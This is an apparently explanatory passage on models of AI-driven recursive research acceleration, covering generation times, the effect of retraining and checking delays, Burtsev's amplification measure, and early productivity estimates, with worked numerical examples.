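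*k* depends on whether small experiments remain informative. If a fixed-size trial is enough to choose upgrades for a much larger model, better efficiency reduces the compute needed for every trial. If each trial has to use a model near the largest size, developers may use the saved compute to make the trial larger. Forethought also expects AI researchers to get more from each experiment, for example by finding bugs before it starts and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. But it notes that past researchers could look for ideas that worked only at scales they had recently become able to run. With fixed hardware, that supply of ideas would end, so good ideas might run out faster than one would estimate from historical data.

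The formula may even overstate the loop's potential to accelerate, because under it enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If progress eventually needs more experiments however much labour is available, and the number of useful experiments can't grow, the loop can't keep accelerating at any value of *λ*/*β*.

### When each round takes time

Jones's equation also assumes that every gain helps with research as soon as somebody finds it. In a real loop, a better training method helps little until the developer has used it to train a successor, checked that successor and put it to work. The time this takes is part of the generation time, and more labour may not shorten it.

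In its 2026 paper, Forethought proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times of all future rounds add up to a finite total and capability keeps rising without limit. If every round must take at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the gains are.

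Growth can still be faster than exponential. Under the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with *A* starting at 1 and time in months, *A* becomes infinite after one month if gains take effect continuously. If the system instead adds *A*² at the end of each month, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after five months.

Even ordinary exponential growth can be extremely fast. A system that doubles its capability in each one-month cycle is 4,096 times as capable after a year. If checking lengthens the cycle to two months, growth is still exponential, but the system is only 64 times as capable after a year.

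In the earlier example of a new model, training, automated evaluation and a 28-day field trial took 71 days. Five such rounds fit into a year, so a system whose capability doubles each round becomes 32 times as capable. Without the field trial, eight rounds fit and the system becomes 256 times as capable. A developer in a race would have a strong reason to shorten the trial, unless doing so let through enough bad upgrades to cancel the advantage.

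Forethought estimates that one round of the feedback loop can take seconds for a change to the code around a model, months for a change to pretraining (the long first stage of training), and decades for a new method of making chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Forethought expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the other parts also change. Averaging testing times across all upgrades would be misleading, because thousands of quick changes to prompts may matter less than one new training method.

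Forethought thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time, a limit on how short each round of improvement can get. In one possible scenario it describes, capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally slows as the system runs out of possible improvements. If checks prevent shorter rounds, they set the speed of the second exponential phase.

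### Solomonoff's shrinking cycles

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop in which each round is shorter than the last. As Forethought presents it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AI systems think twice as fast, so if the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months. The doublings add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

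If each round also includes a one-month check that never gets shorter, the rounds take 25 months, 13, 7, 4, 2.5 and so on, always staying longer than one month. After about four years, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. The check then takes up a growing part of each round, and growth approaches one doubling a month. By the end of the fifth year, computers are 4,096 times as fast as at the start.

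If the check gets faster along with the computers, it adds little delay. A check that takes one month in the first round and half as long in each round as in the one before adds only two months in total, so the loop still reaches infinity after 50 months. Checks limited by computing speed may shrink in this way, but field trials and factory production times may not.

Solomonoff's example leaves out other obstacles. Forethought points out that continued chip progress has required more and more labour and money, and that chips have physical limits. The comparison is useful even if speed never becomes infinite, because the infinite value only marks a date before which something outside the equation must slow the process.

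### Retraining each generation

The time needed to train a successor is a good test case for how a slow step affects the loop. Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the effect in two ways.

The first is a short theoretical argument. It assumes that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. To double the pace of the whole loop, the developer must also halve the training time. One extra doubling of efficiency can do this by letting the developer train an equally capable model with half the computing. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without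 retraining, the loop needs two.

By the same reasoning, if there were also a separate check that one doubling of efficiency could halve, doubling the pace would take seven such doublings instead of six. A check that can't be shortened may take up a small share of the first round, but its share grows as the other steps speed up, and eventually no number of doublings can double the pace again.

The second estimate comes from a simulation that starts when AI first automates all AI research. The table shows how many months pass before the model's software efficiency becomes infinite.

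| Software doublings needed to double the pace of progress | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long, a much larger delay than the 20% in the theoretical argument. The delay is larger because the simulation has automation arrive suddenly, when training runs are still long, while the theoretical argument assumes developers shorten them gradually as AI takes over more of the work. So the delay from a slow test depends partly on how much warning developers have and whether they use it to build faster tests.

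Both estimates allow training time to keep shrinking towards zero. This is possible only if developers can split each run across more chips or train in fewer steps, and Forethought accepts that retraining could slow the loop much more if neither is possible. In its 2026 paper, Forethought is more sceptical that such reductions could continue indefinitely. The two positions are mostly the same for the early period, when a two-month run could become a one-week run, but differ on how long the acceleration could last.

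### The share of gains that survives

Checking also affects which upgrades reach the next generation. Burtsev includes this in his measure of whether an extra gain grows or fades as it passes around the loop:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability would raise later research productivity if none of the effect were lost in evaluation, training and deployment. *χ* is the share of the effect that survives these steps, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. An extra gain grows from round to round if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1.

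With *a* = 3 and *σ* = 2, a loop that keeps half of the possible effect has *R* = 0.75. If better evaluation raises the share to 80%, *R* rises to 1.2, and the loop amplifies gains instead of damping them, even though the AI systems are no better at proposing upgrades. In Burtsev's model, hiring more researchers or buying more computing can speed up progress without changing *R*, so better checking can sometimes turn a damping loop into an amplifying one when more researchers or computing would not.

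*χ* can be high even when people review the proposals, provided they are quick and accurate, and it can be low in a fully automated loop if most proposals fail. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the work AI does without people. Burtsev also notes that *χ* may fall as the number of proposals rises, because reviewers and experiments can't keep up.

Burtsev's limit on the rate of amplification is (ln *R*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the delay before a gain helps with later research. When *a*/*σ* is 2, a quick check that keeps 60% of the possible effect and gives a total delay of six months makes *R* 1.2, so an extra gain can double at most once every 23 months. A thorough check that keeps 80% but makes the delay nine months raises *R* to 1.6, so the gain can double at most once every 13 months.

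The slower check makes this loop faster unless the total delay exceeds about 15 months. People who argue that checking acts as a brake usually count the time a check takes, but the loop also loses time when a poor check discards good upgrades or lets through bad ones that cancel them out. The advantage is large in this example because *R* starts close to 1. A loop with a much higher *R* would gain less from a better check and be slowed more by the delay.

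Burtsev's simulations also suggest that feedback from AI can speed up progress even if *R* does not stay above 1. In one, *R* stays below 1 throughout, yet the feedback shortens the time to reach his illustrative threshold for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. In another, *R* rises slightly above 1 for a while and the time falls to about 25 years. He chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour, because nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ* for a real developer.

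### What measurements show so far

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by about 9%, which is below the 15% threshold. This estimate is the closest thing to a measurement.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, which implies that *λ*/*β* is about 1. A 1% rise in efficiency raises the index by an estimated 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains its acceleration only if each point raises research effort by at least the threshold of about 1/6.5, or 15%.

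The 9% figure is calculated from Anthropic data. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean a return of only 4% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

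However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity had reached 1.5 times its original level after the first eight points and four times that original level after the next eight, the return over the last eight would be 13%, close to the threshold.

The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency across the whole development process rises tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, *λ*/*β* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated return. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop wasn't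 sustaining its own acceleration.

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either. Burtsev points out that progress can be fast when *R* is below 1, and that a loop with *R* just above 1 may at first look like ordinary growth. Forethought's 2026 paper adds that even monthly growth that rose from 10% to 20% to 30% would not show that capability was heading towards infinity at a finite date. It suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

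Neither the 9% estimate nor METR's result measures checking separately. If AI makes a researcher four times as productive, the gain may come from writing code faster, choosing better ideas or testing them sooner. Two developers could have the same total gain even if one spends a fifth of its effort on checking and the other four-fifths.

Experiments could give better answers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to show how well one can replace the other. This would be expensive with human researchers, but AI agents could take their place. It would be quicker to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Researchers could also test how often algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, which bears directly on *k*. Only a few companies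 have enough computing power to do this at the largest scale.

To isolate the effect of checking, a developer could give similar groups of agents the same computing power and starting system, but require different amounts of evidence before they adopt an upgrade. After several rounds, the developer could compare how well the resulting systems do research. It could then get a first estimate of *c* by repeating the experiment with more capable agents and recording how much of their effort goes into checking each time.
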